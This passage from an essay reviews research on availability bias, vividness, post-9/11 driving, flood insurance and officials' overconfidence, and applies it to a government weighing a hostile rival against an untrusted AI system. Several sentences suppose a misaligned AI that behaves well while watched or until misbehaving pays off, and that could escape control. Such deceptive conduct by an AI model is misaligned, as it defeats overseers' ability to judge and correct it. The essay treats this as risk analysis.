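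Press coverage may explain some of this. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days. The newspaper reported no deaths from diabetes. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them 15 times as much space. About 70% of both the students and the League members thought homicide was more common. Across all the causes, the number of reported deaths had a correlation of 0.59 with these relative errors, accounting for about a third of their variation. Knowing someone who had died of a cause had a correlation of only 0.19 with the errors.

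A correlation can't show that newspapers caused the errors, because editors and readers may find the same deaths memorable. Still, unlike diabetes, a homicide has a culprit and a story, as does an attack by a human rival.

One pair of causes of death, smallpox and the smallpox vaccine, resembles the government's choice between a known enemy and a risky remedy. Smallpox had killed no one in the United States since 1949, while the vaccine killed about eight people a year. Only 26% of students and 56% of League members said the vaccine killed more people. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people may have confused how often smallpox kills those who catch it with how many people die of it.

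Participants could not correct their errors even when the researchers told them to avoid these biases. Warning officials about availability bias may therefore achieve little.

### Dangers that are hard to picture

When a danger has no precedent, people may look for the closest thing they remember. Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician who decides that a patient is unlikely to attempt suicide because the patient does not resemble any suicidal patient the clinician has met. A security official could likewise dismiss the danger from an AI system because it does not resemble any enemy the country has faced.

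Precedent can also limit how bad a loss people consider. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Kates, who found that people on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Officials who treated past software failures the same way would underestimate the size of an AI catastrophe, even if they got its probability right. In the worked example, the AI has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10. If the worst loss officials could imagine was 1, they would calculate an expected loss of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for the AI, compared with 0.10 for the rival, and they would turn the system on.

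The most direct evidence on hard-to-picture dangers comes from Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told students that an illness was becoming more common on campus. Some students read about easily imagined symptoms, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while others read about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Half of the students only read the description. The rest also tried to imagine having the illness and wrote about how they would feel.

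Students who imagined the symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the hard symptoms made the illness seem less likely. The students apparently took their difficulty as a sign that they would not fall ill. This supports Tversky and Kahneman's conjecture that people consider an event unlikely when they can't think of a reasonable story about it.

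An exercise meant to help officials imagine an AI catastrophe could therefore leave them less worried than before if they spend ten minutes struggling to work out how software could bring down a state. Asking them for a dozen routes to catastrophe could make this worse, if the German results apply to dangers as well as to personality. A ready-made story, such as one of the existing detailed AI takeover scenarios, would spare them the struggle but might persuade them too easily.

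The comparison with AI is inexact because Sherman and colleagues' students had trouble imagining what the illness would feel like but did not have to work out how they might catch it. With AI, the path to the disaster may be as hard to picture as the disaster. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judging complex events consider only simple stories, in which most things stay the same and few changes interact. Such a story can describe an attack by a neighbour, but not a catastrophe that depends on hidden aims, failed safeguards and officials who have come to rely on the system.

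### Learning from experience without a disaster

The experiments on stated probabilities suggest that people give small chances too much weight. But Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that people who learn the odds from experience often give small chances too little weight.

In one experiment, students chose between gambles with small sums at stake. Some read a description of the odds, while others saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which produced a result from one of the gambles. The second group could press both buttons as often as they liked before making a choice that counted, and typically stopped after about 15 presses in total.

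In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

Many of the students who used the buttons would never have seen the large loss. If a loss has a 10% chance of occurring on each press, a student who presses seven times has about a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing it. Many of the students who did see the loss would have seen it at less than its true rate. The most recent results also influenced the students' choices more than earlier ones did.

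Fox and Hadar (2006) argue in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* that small samples explain most of the finding. When they replaced the true odds with the frequencies that students had seen, the choices looked much like those people make from stated odds. On this account, the students misjudged the probability and then weighed it normally.

An official who uses an AI system every day is in much the same position as a student pressing buttons. Suppose the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously on each task. The official has a 74% chance of seeing no failure in 300 tasks (0.999^300), and may well come to trust it. The record is even less informative if the system is misaligned and behaves well until it can gain something by misbehaving, because its past behavior is then not a fair sample of its later behavior.

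Officials in a country that has lived beside a hostile neighbour for thirty quiet years could underestimate the chance of an attack for the same reason. If the neighbour attacked last year, though, they would tend to overestimate the chance of another, because people give more weight to recent events. No one has yet experienced an AI catastrophe, so recent experience cannot correct an underestimate of that risk before one happens.

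### Why added detail can make an event seem likelier

Every extra detail in a prediction gives it another way to be wrong. If A and B are two events, the probability that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and this can never exceed the probability of B alone, since every case in which both happen is a case in which B happens. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge the combination to be more likely than one of its parts. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, mentions a simple example. People tend to think that more words on a page end in "ing" than have "n" as their next-to-last letter, although every word in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one.

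*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the same error among experts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

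The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the suspension easier to imagine than one with no stated cause. Each forecaster saw only one version. This matters because people who see both may take "a suspension" to mean "a suspension without an invasion", in which case their answers would not be contradictory.

The two averages are mathematically inconsistent, but this doesn't show which one is wrong. The detailed story may have led forecasters to exaggerate the danger, or the brief question may have led them to overlook an invasion as a possible cause. A detailed account of an AI catastrophe could likewise make people exaggerate the danger or alert them to a cause they had overlooked.

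A detailed story can lead someone to overestimate one route to catastrophe and still underestimate the total danger. Suppose an AI catastrophe could happen by ten separate routes, each with a probability of 0.2%, for a total of 2%. An official reads a gripping account of one route and judges its probability to be 1%, five times the true figure. If he thinks of no other routes, he has still underestimated the total danger by half. This could happen, because Tversky and Kahneman suggest in their 1973 paper that producing one specific scenario can stop others from coming to mind.

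Vivid detail can also affect how much people will pay. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. People offered an average of $14.12 for a policy that covered death from an act of terrorism and $12.03 for one that covered death for any reason, even though the second policy also covers terrorism and so cannot be worth less.

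This study is especially relevant to a visible rival because the word "terrorism" brings to mind a human enemy. But we can't tell from a price whether people thought a terrorist attack was more likely than a fatal flight in general, or dreaded it more and gave little thought to the odds.

### Doubts about vividness

Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed laboratory studies in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found little evidence that vivid information influences people more than dull information. Concrete language usually had no more effect on people's judgments than dry language, and adding photographs or video usually made little difference. Stories about individuals did tend to influence people more than statistics, but stories and statistics differ in many ways, so vividness may not be the reason.

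Later work was more favourable. The experiments that Blondé and Girandola pooled showed modest effects on attitudes and intentions rather than on judged probability.

The weak results are consistent with Sherman and colleagues' findings, because a colourful message does not always make an event easier to imagine, and people can easily imagine familiar symptoms from a plain list. For a danger without precedent, how easily people can imagine it may matter more than how striking the description is.

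Taylor and Thompson also suggested that vividness matters more when vivid and dull information compete for attention. In many of the experiments they reviewed, each person saw only one kind. A government has to consider a familiar enemy and an unfamiliar AI danger together, so the average laboratory result may understate how much the enemy draws attention away from the AI.

### The As-If Machine

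More recently, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a set of AI agents that help people imagine policy risks they have never experienced. The agents ask a person about their life and then write the opening of a story in which a particular event affects that person. The person continues the story for six or seven minutes, and the AI suggests short phrases that they can accept or ignore. The researchers added the opening because early users found it hard to imagine how such an event could plausibly begin.

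Two preregistered experiments with American adults tested the system. In the first, which had 1,007 participants, the main group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, which had 894 participants, the main group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same general topic, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

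The main outcome was psychological closeness, or how near a risk feels to one's own life. The researchers also measured policy attitudes, such as support for spending. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the As-If group scored than each comparison group.

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
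| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average person in the As-If group felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert story. A difference of 0.90 raises this to about 82%.

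The experiments show that felt closeness increased, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask how likely participants thought the funding cuts or the cyberattack were. Greater support for spending doesn't show that judged probability rose, because people may support spending after realising how much they would lose, without thinking the event any more likely. Many participants in the satellite study said that writing the story had shown them how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card, so they had learned about the size of the loss.

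The closeness questions were also very similar to the task. One asked people whether they could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding would affect them, just after some had spent six minutes imagining that. The increase in policy support is therefore more impressive than the increase in closeness, but it was large only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The funding study fits this explanation, since the system increased closeness relative to the expert story more among people who knew little about the topic (0.55) than among those who knew more (0.16). If this explanation is right, a similar exercise might change officials' views of an unfamiliar AI danger more than their views of a rival they have studied for years.

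Specific details sometimes made the stories less believable. Some participants said the 14-month wait helped them picture the problem, while others rejected it as unrealistic. In the satellite study, implausibility was the most common theme among the substantive criticisms (29 of 78), and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Support for satellite security still rose substantially. Adding detail to an account of an AI catastrophe could give sceptical officials something specific to reject, even if it makes the danger feel closer for others.

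Both experiments measured answers immediately after the task, so it is unclear how long the changes last. The expert story about science funding described doctors curing a girl's cancer, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of personal relevance from the effect of good versus bad news. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the whole system at once, so they cannot say whether the personal details, the prepared opening or the act of writing produced the effects.

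They warn that someone could use such a system to make a real or invented risk feel personally relevant. The same tool could help officials picture a rival's attack or a misaligned AI, and whoever chose the scenario would decide which danger felt close.

### Availability cascades

People also make dangers easier for one another to recall. Sunstein describes a loop in which discussion makes a risk more vivid, which makes people more likely to discuss it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein call this kind of loop an availability cascade, in which a danger also seems more plausible as repeated public mention makes it easier to recall.

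They identify two reasons people join in. Someone who knows little about a danger may reasonably assume that others who sound worried know more. Someone with private doubts may keep quiet, or even express concern, to avoid seeming foolish or uncaring. In both cases, each new warning seems like independent evidence but may only repeat earlier ones. If a hundred officials warn of an attack after reading the same intelligence report, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the report.

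Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately start or feed a cascade, such as activists, politicians or companies. A government could publicise a rival's threats to win support for a military programme, and a campaign group could publicise frightening stories about AI. Because attention is limited, a cascade about one danger may also leave the other out of public discussion. Sunstein notes that availability can make people complacent about risks they seldom hear of.

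Sunstein argues that officials are as prone to the availability heuristic as anyone else, and that elected officials also respond to public alarm. A minister who thinks the AI is the greater danger may still turn it on if voters talk only about the rival.

People talk more about a danger when it grows, so a cascade does not prove that the danger is exaggerated. One test is whether concern follows new evidence. If reports of a rival's hostility double while its forces and conduct stay the same, repetition is a likely explanation for the increase. The test is harder to apply to AI because the incidents of 2026 gave people both new evidence and a reason to repeat old fears.

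## Behaviour after terrorist attacks and towards impersonal hazards

Participants in most of the laboratory experiments had little to lose. After a real attack or flood, people's lives and savings depend on how they judge danger, so their behaviour is a tougher test of whether fear and recent memory change decisions. It is also harder to interpret, because no experimenter holds other factors constant.

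### Driving after 11 September 2001

After al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed some 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Those who drove instead took a greater risk, since driving about 12 miles carries the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, cites this comparison and estimates how many people died because they avoided flying. The travellers' choice is one of the closest real parallels to the government's, because they avoided a human enemy by accepting a larger danger that involved no enemy.

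Nobody records how many people drive because they are afraid to fly, so Gigerenzer looked for indirect evidence. Air travel fell by 20% in October 2001, 17% in November and 12% in December, compared with the same months of 2000. Road traffic rose, as the table shows. Each figure in the table is the change from the same months a year earlier.

| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
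| January to August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

To estimate the extra deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine crashes a month because the first eight months of 2001 were slightly above that average. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline predicted. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, this gives 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes. Gigerenzer stresses that this is an estimate and that a non-experimental study cannot rule out every other explanation.

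The excess was about 125 crashes a month, roughly 4% of the usual number. In the baseline years, a given month's count typically differed from its average by up to about 115, so a single month with an excess of this size would not be remarkable. The evidence is stronger than that because all 12 months were above the baseline, and most were above the highest count for that month in the previous five years.

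The traffic figures fit the theory best in the last three months of 2001, when driving grew most on rural interstates, which people use for long journeys. By the following spring and summer, driving was growing less on those roads than on roads overall, which a switch from flying would not explain. Yet 1,188 of the 1,505 extra crashes happened in 2002. The last row of the table compares traffic with a year when it was already high, so a return to the old level would have appeared as a clear fall. Driving apparently had not returned to its baseline by then, although fatal crashes had.

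### Fear, stress and open roads

Gigerenzer had first estimated 353 extra road deaths for the last three months of 2001 alone, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalysed those months and found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, explain the disagreement. Between 1970 and 2004, Americans typically drove 2.91% more in a given month than in the same month a year earlier. By that standard, driving grew at an ordinary rate in late 2001, after unusually slow growth earlier that year.

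Su and colleagues found more road deaths in the Northeast, where the attacks took place, although people there were not driving significantly more. Police in the region also issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Su and colleagues concluded that stress had made people drive worse. If so, those deaths did not result from a bad choice between two dangers, and they are weak evidence of how a government would choose between a rival and an AI system.

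Ayton and colleagues describe a 2012 reply by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, who analysed all 50 states and Washington, D.C. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per person from the previous year, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months over the five years before. The increase was weakly associated with closeness to New York, which they used as a proxy for fear, and much more strongly associated with the number of highway miles or registered cars per person. Traffic deaths rose where driving rose, but did not vary with distance from New York.

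This result is consistent with both fear and opportunity contributing to the increase in driving. Highways and cars were there in August too, so something must have prompted people to use them more in October. Distance from New York is also a crude measure of fear, because the whole country watched the attacks on television. Most likely, fear made people avoid planes, and open roads let them drive instead. But longer security queues at airports could also have discouraged people from flying, and no one can tell from traffic counts which reason mattered to a particular driver.

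Two later attacks show how much the effects of avoiding one form of transport depend on the alternatives. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that Spaniards avoided trains afterwards, but highway traffic and fatal accidents also fell. Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States and better public transport. It also had long experience of terrorism, which may have made one more attack less shocking.

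London also had long experience of bombs, but some people there do seem to have switched from the Underground to bicycles. In July 2005, four bombs on three Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used the trends of other years to predict how much people would have travelled without the attacks. Over the next nine months, people made 55.6 million fewer Underground journeys than predicted (7.1%), while a survey of main roads counted 10.6% more bicycle journeys. London had about 16 times as many deaths per billion trips by bicycle as by Underground. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists were killed or injured than predicted, a rise of 15.4%, while car casualties did not increase. Cyclist casualties had already been 35 above the prediction in the first half of the year, so the bombs may not account for all 214.

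A government can respond to a feared rival by relying on a powerful AI system only if it has one. A government with such a system ready to use is like an American with a car and a highway nearby. If the parallel holds, how easily the government can turn to the system may affect its decision as much as how strongly it fears the rival.

Hindsight can make these travellers seem less reasonable than they were. Ayton and colleagues point out that more attacks could have followed, and some were attempted. A man tried to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after 11 September, and four more bombs failed in London two weeks after the first attacks there. The 12-mile comparison implies that a 600-mile drive carries roughly the normal risk of 50 flights, so driving for safety made sense only for someone who thought flying had become about 50 times as dangerous. A traveller might have believed that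 in September 2001, but the belief was harder to defend a year later, when no further hijackings had succeeded.

People who live with a danger may also stop avoiding it. During the wave of attacks in Israel between 2000 and 2003, foreign tourists' visits to Israeli hotels fell sharply, while Israelis' visits hardly fell. Yechiam and colleagues, whose study Ayton and colleagues discuss, suggest that Israelis became less afraid because they went out many times without harm. Another possible explanation is that foreigners gave up little by staying away, since they could take their holiday elsewhere.

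### Insurance that people buy after the flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases across the United States through 643 major floods. The federal government sets the price of this insurance and hardly changes it after a flood, so price cannot explain a change in demand. Most places also have decades of flood records and detailed public maps, so residents should learn little about the odds from one more flood.

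Even so, the share of homeowners with insurance in flooded communities rose by as much as 9%. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. This rise and fall did not appear when he simulated how people would behave if they correctly revised their estimates from 50 years of flood records.

Television seems to spread the reaction. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their purchases by about a third as much, and the increase lasted six years. Local stations in these markets ran about three times as many stories about floods. Once Gallagher controlled for television markets, physical distance from the flood made little difference. Dry communities also reacted just as strongly to floods in places with very different flood histories from their own, even though those floods were weaker evidence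 about their own risk.

Availability would explain this pattern, since a flood is easiest to recall just after it happens, but Gallagher identifies other possibilities. Residents may forget old floods, or they may move away and be replaced by newcomers who consider only the floods they have lived through. Purchases returned to normal faster in places with growing populations, which supports the second explanation. In that case, the cause would be closer to newcomers' ignorance of past floods than to biased memory.

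The rise and fall does not show whether people worried too much after a flood or too little before it. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance. If most people underestimate the risk of flooding, a recent flood may bring their estimate closer to the truth. But the government charges most homeowners 30% to 40% more than the damage it expects, so some could reasonably decline insurance. Gallagher thinks multi-year contracts would probably help homeowners by holding them to a decision they made while they remembered the flood.

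Memory can also make people complacent. In The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein discusses people who ignored official warnings before Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. Someone who easily recalls false alarms may decide that the next warning is false too. People who have heard several failed predictions of AI disaster could dismiss a sound one in the same way.

An AI incident could worry officials for a while, as a flood worries homeowners, but Gallagher's study of homeowners gives little idea of how long that worry would last. The homeowners were reacting to the hazard they feared, whereas an attempted hack by an AI agent only distantly resembles a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

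### Terrorism and global warming

*On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2007) tries to explain why Americans supported major steps against terrorism but were fairly indifferent to global warming. In the first years of this century, climate change produced far fewer memorable images than floods or terrorist attacks. Sunstein argues that people weigh costs and benefits intuitively, and that availability, probability neglect, outrage and short-sightedness distort the result. He predicted that Americans would support significant action on climate only if it seemed cheap or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, convinced them that they had much to gain fairly soon.

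Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, explains more fully the lack of alarm about climate change. She argues that people act on a danger when they feel worried, and that experiencing harm is more effective at causing worry than reading or hearing about it. Few Americans had knowingly experienced harm from climate change. Descriptions of global warming were statistical and concerned a distant future, which people tend to picture in abstract terms that arouse little feeling. Cutting emissions, by contrast, required immediate sacrifices that people could picture clearly.

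The name of a danger can change how much people fear it. Weber cites research in which reports of "mad cow disease" caused more fear than reports that used the illness's scientific name. "Loss of control" and "misalignment" are closer to the scientific name, so they may frighten people less than a more vivid term would.

Weber also suggests that people have a limited capacity for worry. In a study she describes, Argentine farmers rated how much they worried about the weather, politics and prices while planning their crops, then did so again with a forecast of bad weather. The second time, they worried more about the weather but less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Weber sees the same pattern in the United States after 11 September, when concern about terrorism grew and concern about the environment and civil liberties seems to have declined.

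This is the most direct reason in Weber's work to expect fear of a rival to reduce attention to AI. During a crisis, an official might stop thinking about an AI catastrophe even if they still put its chance at 2%. However, the farmers were individuals rating their own feelings, whereas a government can assign one team to the rival and another to AI.

The single-action bias, as Weber calls it, could affect officials who do worry about the AI. People often take one step against a danger, feel relieved and take no more, even if a better step was available. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking for others. Farmers worried about climate change tended to change their irrigation, pricing or lobbying, but rarely more than one of these. Officials might likewise order one safety test of the AI system and feel that they had dealt with the problem.

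Climate change is an imperfect model for AI misalignment. Weber reports that how risky a hazard feels depends largely on dread, which is greatest when people feel they have no control and the harm could be catastrophic, and on how new and hard to detect the hazard is. Gradual warming seems familiar and manageable, since people can imagine moving somewhere cooler. An AI system that escaped control would be new, hard to detect and possibly catastrophic, so on these measures it resembles a nuclear accident more than gradual warming. People who take the possibility seriously could therefore dread it more than they dread an ordinary enemy.

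### Whether a human culprit matters

Terrorism and global warming differ in speed, distance, familiarity and the cost of acting, as well as in whether someone intends the harm, so comparing them cannot show that a human enemy has its own effect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, argue that people overreact to frightening environmental risks partly because other people usually impose them, which arouses indignation. On that view, a careless company, like a terrorist, can provoke an excessive response.

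Ames and Fiske tested the effect of intent more directly in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). Participants read accounts of identical harms that differed in whether someone had caused them on purpose. They judged the intentional harm to be worse. They also gave higher estimates of the financial damage, even when they were paid for accuracy. Their desire to blame the culprit statistically accounted for the difference.

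In *The Devil You Know* (2005), Small and Loewenstein let people who had cooperated in a game for money penalise a player who had been selfish. The experiment varied only whether the number identifying that player had already been drawn. People punished more severely when it had, although they learned nothing from it about the player's character or conduct. Their reported anger explained the difference.

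These results suggest that officials may react more strongly to a visible rival, which is identified and acts intentionally, than to an equally destructive accident. But neither experiment measured fear or people's estimates of the chance of future harm. Ames and Fiske's result concerns the size of a loss, not its probability. In the worked example, officials whose anger made them count the loss from an attack as more than twice its actual size would turn the system on, even if they had every probability right.

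Misaligned AI doesn't fit neatly into either class. An official who thinks of the system as an agent with its own aims may react to it much as she would to an enemy, with anger as well as fear. If she thinks of it as faulty software, she would see the same catastrophe as an accident, and Ames and Fiske's results suggest that she would judge the damage less severe. It is also unclear whether the system counts as an identified wrongdoer, because it has a name and a known location but its misalignment is only suspected. Officials could also blame the company that built it, in which case both the rival and the AI threat would have a human culprit.

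### An enemy that responds

Reacting more strongly to an enemy than to an accident can make sense, because an enemy may attack again if its first attack goes unpunished, whereas retaliation has no effect on the chance of another flood. Suppose a rival carries out a small raid that causes a loss of 0.01. If ignoring the raid would raise the chance of a full attack from 10% to 15%, and a full attack would cause a loss of 1, then ignoring it adds 0.05 to the expected loss. A response that prevented this increase at a loss of 0.03 would be worth making, even though that is three times the loss from the raid and an observer who counted only the deaths so far would call it an overreaction.

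The same reasoning partly justifies worrying more about terrorism than its death toll seems to warrant. Past deaths are a good guide to next year's car accidents but a poorer guide to terrorism, because attackers look for new weaknesses, while drivers as a group do not change their plans to defeat road safety measures.

However, an adaptive enemy does not always justify a stronger response. Gigerenzer warns that terrorists can do further harm through the fear they cause, as they may have done on American roads. A rival that knew its neighbour had an unsafe AI system could benefit from frightening the neighbour into using it.

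The benefits of deterrence must also outweigh the danger of the system that provides it. In the worked example, using the AI has an expected loss 0.10 higher than refusing it. The AI would be the better choice only if ending the rival's threat brought further benefits worth more than 0.10, such as discouraging other enemies. Officials who cite deterrence should be able to explain where those benefits would come from.

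A misaligned AI might adapt too, by behaving well while people are watching it, which is a reason to treat it more like an enemy than like a flood. Deterrence is less likely to work on it, because a threat of retaliation works only if the threatened party cares about the punishment, and officials who do not know what a system wants cannot know which punishments it would care about.

### Cost-benefit analysis and public dread

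In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis as a corrective to excessive fear, because it forces officials to consider how likely a harm is and what other effects their response would have. Someone comparing flying with driving in this way would have had to count road deaths, which a traveller frightened of hijackers could easily overlook.

Stewart and Mueller, whose estimates Ayton and colleagues report, calculated that the increase in American homeland security spending after 11 September cost between $64 million and $600 million a year for each life it saved. American regulators usually aim to spend between $1 million and $10 million per life saved. Stewart and Mueller's estimates depend on how many attacks the spending prevented, which is hard to know when the enemy adapts.

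In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein argues that fear is itself harmful and leads to other harms, so governments should reduce it, even when the odds don't justify it, if the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. This could count in favour of using the AI. If dread of the neighbour makes people miserable and keeps investors away, removing the neighbour's weapons would do more good than just preventing attacks. But the public might dread the AI instead, and there may be safer ways to reassure people than switching on a system that its own engineers distrust.

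Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). Slovic had long maintained that ordinary people judge risk by more than expected deaths, considering, for example, whether those exposed had any choice, and the reply added that people's views of danger express their views of how society should work. Weber describes research in the same tradition, which found that strongly hierarchical groups tend to see industrial technology as an opportunity, while more egalitarian groups see it as a threat to their way of life. A government that treats such views as arithmetical mistakes and lets experts overrule them is taking sides in a political dispute.

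The objection is strongest when people disagree about what would count as a loss. A country may reasonably prefer a somewhat greater risk of war to having an unelected machine make decisions about its defence, and a count of expected deaths would leave out that preference. A broader cost-benefit analysis could include it, but someone would first have to decide how much self-government is worth, and economists have no special authority to decide that.

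The objection is weaker when people disagree about facts. Someone who values choice highly is still wrong if she thinks a long drive is safer than a flight. Cultural values may explain why people believe a false probability, but it is still false. Governments could therefore let public debate settle how to value each loss, while judging probability estimates by ordinary standards of evidence.

The larger difficulty in choosing between a rival and an untrusted AI is that those standards may not yield an estimate. Officials can still use cost-benefit analysis to see which disagreements affect the decision. In the worked example, the decision depends on whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 1%, so experts who estimate it at 2% and 5% agree about what to do. If their estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, the analysis cannot settle the decision, and officials may guard against whichever danger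 they can picture more easily.

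## Leaders and analysts facing a known enemy and an unknown danger

Most of the people in the experiments and field studies were students, travellers or homeowners. Leaders who decide whether to go to war have experience, advisers and secret intelligence, and they know that many lives depend on their decisions. If these advantages protected them from ordinary errors of judgment, the research would have little bearing on a government's choice between a rival and an untrusted AI.

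### Whether officials judge differently

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens and compared how much each experiment changed the two groups' answers. For example, if a warning about casualties cut support for a war by 20 percentage points among citizens and 15 among elites, the difference would be 5 points. Only 19 of his 162 comparisons (11.7%) showed a statistically significant difference after he adjusted for the large number of tests.

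Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed Kertzer's data in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* and found that this result survived many robustness tests. Still, an experiment with few elites could easily miss a moderate difference, so the result doesn't prove that the groups respond identically. Elites and citizens do hold different political attitudes, but Kertzer attributes many of these gaps to basic differences in who belongs to each group rather than to expertise (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?*, 2020).

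*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports how 1,894 military officers and civilian officials judged probabilities. They came from more than 40 NATO members and partners and were studying at advanced military colleges. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Most gave percentages, while some used the verbal scale that American intelligence agencies recommend.

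| Officials' judgment | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90% chance | 57% |
| 10% chance | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

The officials were highly overconfident, about as much as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys. They were especially prone to believing false statements. To check whether the wording had caused this, the researchers reversed some questions for half the officials. For example, half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%.

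The availability heuristic may explain this, since it is easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. People also tend to agree with whatever someone suggests to them. Either way, an agency that regularly asks its staff how likely an attack is will probably get overestimates. Asking how likely an AI system is to be misaligned would probably inflate that estimate too. Officials are used to asking about rivals, so unless someone also asks about the AI, the bias will affect only one side of the comparison.

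These were quick answers to a survey, and officials would put more effort into a real decision. The evidence on working analysts is mixed. Mandel and Barnes, cited in the study, examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. A careful analytic process may therefore correct the errors in officials' first impressions, but leaders don't always use one. In the study's example, senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

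### Personal impressions and military capabilities

Leaders and intelligence analysts may also rely on different evidence about the same enemy. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study three cases: Britain's assessment of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

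She compared three explanations of how observers judge an enemy's intentions. The first is that they look at its capabilities, such as the size of its army. The second is that they look for actions that a state with different intentions would be unlikely to take, such as giving up a valuable base. The third, her own, is selective attention, in which personal biases and the interests and habits of organisations determine which evidence each observer finds credible. The documents strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two.

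Yarhi-Milo found that policymakers sometimes ignored costly signals and paid more attention to vivid information. Private meetings with a foreign leader were an important source of such information. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her, leaders often ignored their own experts' evaluations, while intelligence analysts focused on factors such as military capability.

This is some of the best evidence that vividness affects leaders as well as volunteers, but it does not show that leaders exaggerate the danger from their enemies. Meeting an enemy can make them seem less threatening. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home from meeting Hitler in 1938 believing he had secured peace. Counting weapons has a weakness too, because it shows what an enemy could do but not what it intends.

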